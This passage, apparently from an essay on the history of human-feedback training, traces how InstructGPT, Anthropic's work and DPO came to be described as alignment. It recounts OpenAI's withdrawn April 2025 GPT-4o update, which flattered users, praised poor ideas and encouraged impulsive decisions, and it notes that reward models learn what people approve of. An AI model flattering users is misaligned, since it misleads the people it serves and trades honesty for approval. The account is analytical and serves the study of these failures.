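None of the early projects trained a model on ratings from people using it for their own needs. InstructGPT's labelers rated answers to other people's prompts, and Anthropic paid workers to think of requests. OpenAI came closer in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

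The updated model flattered people. It praised poor ideas, endorsed users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It concluded that several changes that had each looked helpful on their own had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also concluded that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers. Automated evaluations and small user tests had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

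This is weak evidence about user ratings in general, because OpenAI changed several things at once and only some users click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. But it counts against the idea that training on users' own choices would align a model with "user intent". A user can sincerely give a thumbs-up to flattery and later wish the model had been honest. This is an example of Gabriel's distinction between what people choose and what they would want on reflection. Casper and colleagues had warned two years earlier that reward models learn what people approve of, which may differ from what benefits them.

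OpenAI had to overrule its users and decide that their ratings were misleading. That seems right in this case, and it resembles what Ziegler's team did in 2019 when labelers rewarded copied sentences. A lab can collect ratings from users instead of labelers, but it still decides which of the users' preferences to satisfy.

### Influence and sequence

Feedback training may have come to be called alignment because others picked up the description from the early papers' broad wording. Or companies may have needed feedback training to sell chatbots and would have found an attractive name for it whatever the early researchers had written.

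Some links between the documents are on record, while others are only a matter of one thing coming after another:

| Development | Documented influence | Only a sequence in time |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's use of "alignment" | Its researchers cite the 2018 definition, and say they use the language of Askell and colleagues for helpful, honest and harmless | None needed |
| "Helpful, honest and harmless" in other papers | Kirk's review traces it to Askell and colleagues | How far other labs took over the meaning with the words |
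| DPO's "human preferences" | Its researchers cite the earlier papers and train on data from two of them | Whether they took the wording from those papers' abstracts |
| "User preferences" in a 2025 textbook | None in its explanation of DPO | It follows InstructGPT's "user intent" |
| OpenAI's public statements from 2023 on | The company had promised inclusive processes in January 2022 | Whether the promise led to the later statements |

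The influence is clearest in the data. Stiennon's team and Anthropic released their comparisons, and Rafailov's team trained on them, so those labelers' choices shaped another team's models. OpenAI did not release InstructGPT's comparisons, so other researchers could adopt the paper's vocabulary but could not train on its labelers' judgements. Anyone could download the released data without reading the caveats in the papers.

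The evidence for the wording is weaker. Rafailov and colleagues mention improving a model's "alignment with user intent", which is close to InstructGPT's abstract, but they use the phrase when discussing papers on training with written instructions. It was probably in common use by then.

The commercial explanation has strong support as an account of the method's spread. The InstructGPT paper says that companies commonly fine-tuned models on human data. Kirk's review shows that researchers were adapting models to preferences well before chatbots were selling, and one of its two groups of more recent papers had practical aims that any company would share. Labs would very likely have trained chatbots on human judgements even if nobody in alignment research had written about the method.

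Neither the goal of InstructGPT nor its results explain why OpenAI described the work as alignment. In 2021, other researchers had trained two models, FLAN and T0, to follow instructions using collections of academic datasets. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* discusses that work under a separate heading from alignment research, although it too aimed at getting models to do as they are told. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers, but that doesn't make its training method alignment research. OpenAI's team differed in that several of its members had spent years working on alignment and saw the project as part of that work. Without them, OpenAI could have described the method commercially as "instruction-following."

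Commercial interest probably explains how widely labs adopted feedback training, and the early researchers are probably the reason so many people call it alignment. Neither explains very well why later descriptions left out the caveats. OpenAI repeated the caveats in its product announcement, where a purely commercial explanation would predict their absence, and academics with nothing to sell reduced two different stated targets to "human preferences". Citation habits may be enough to explain this. A researcher who needs one clause about earlier work takes the phrase in the abstract, and the abstracts did not specify whose preferences they meant.
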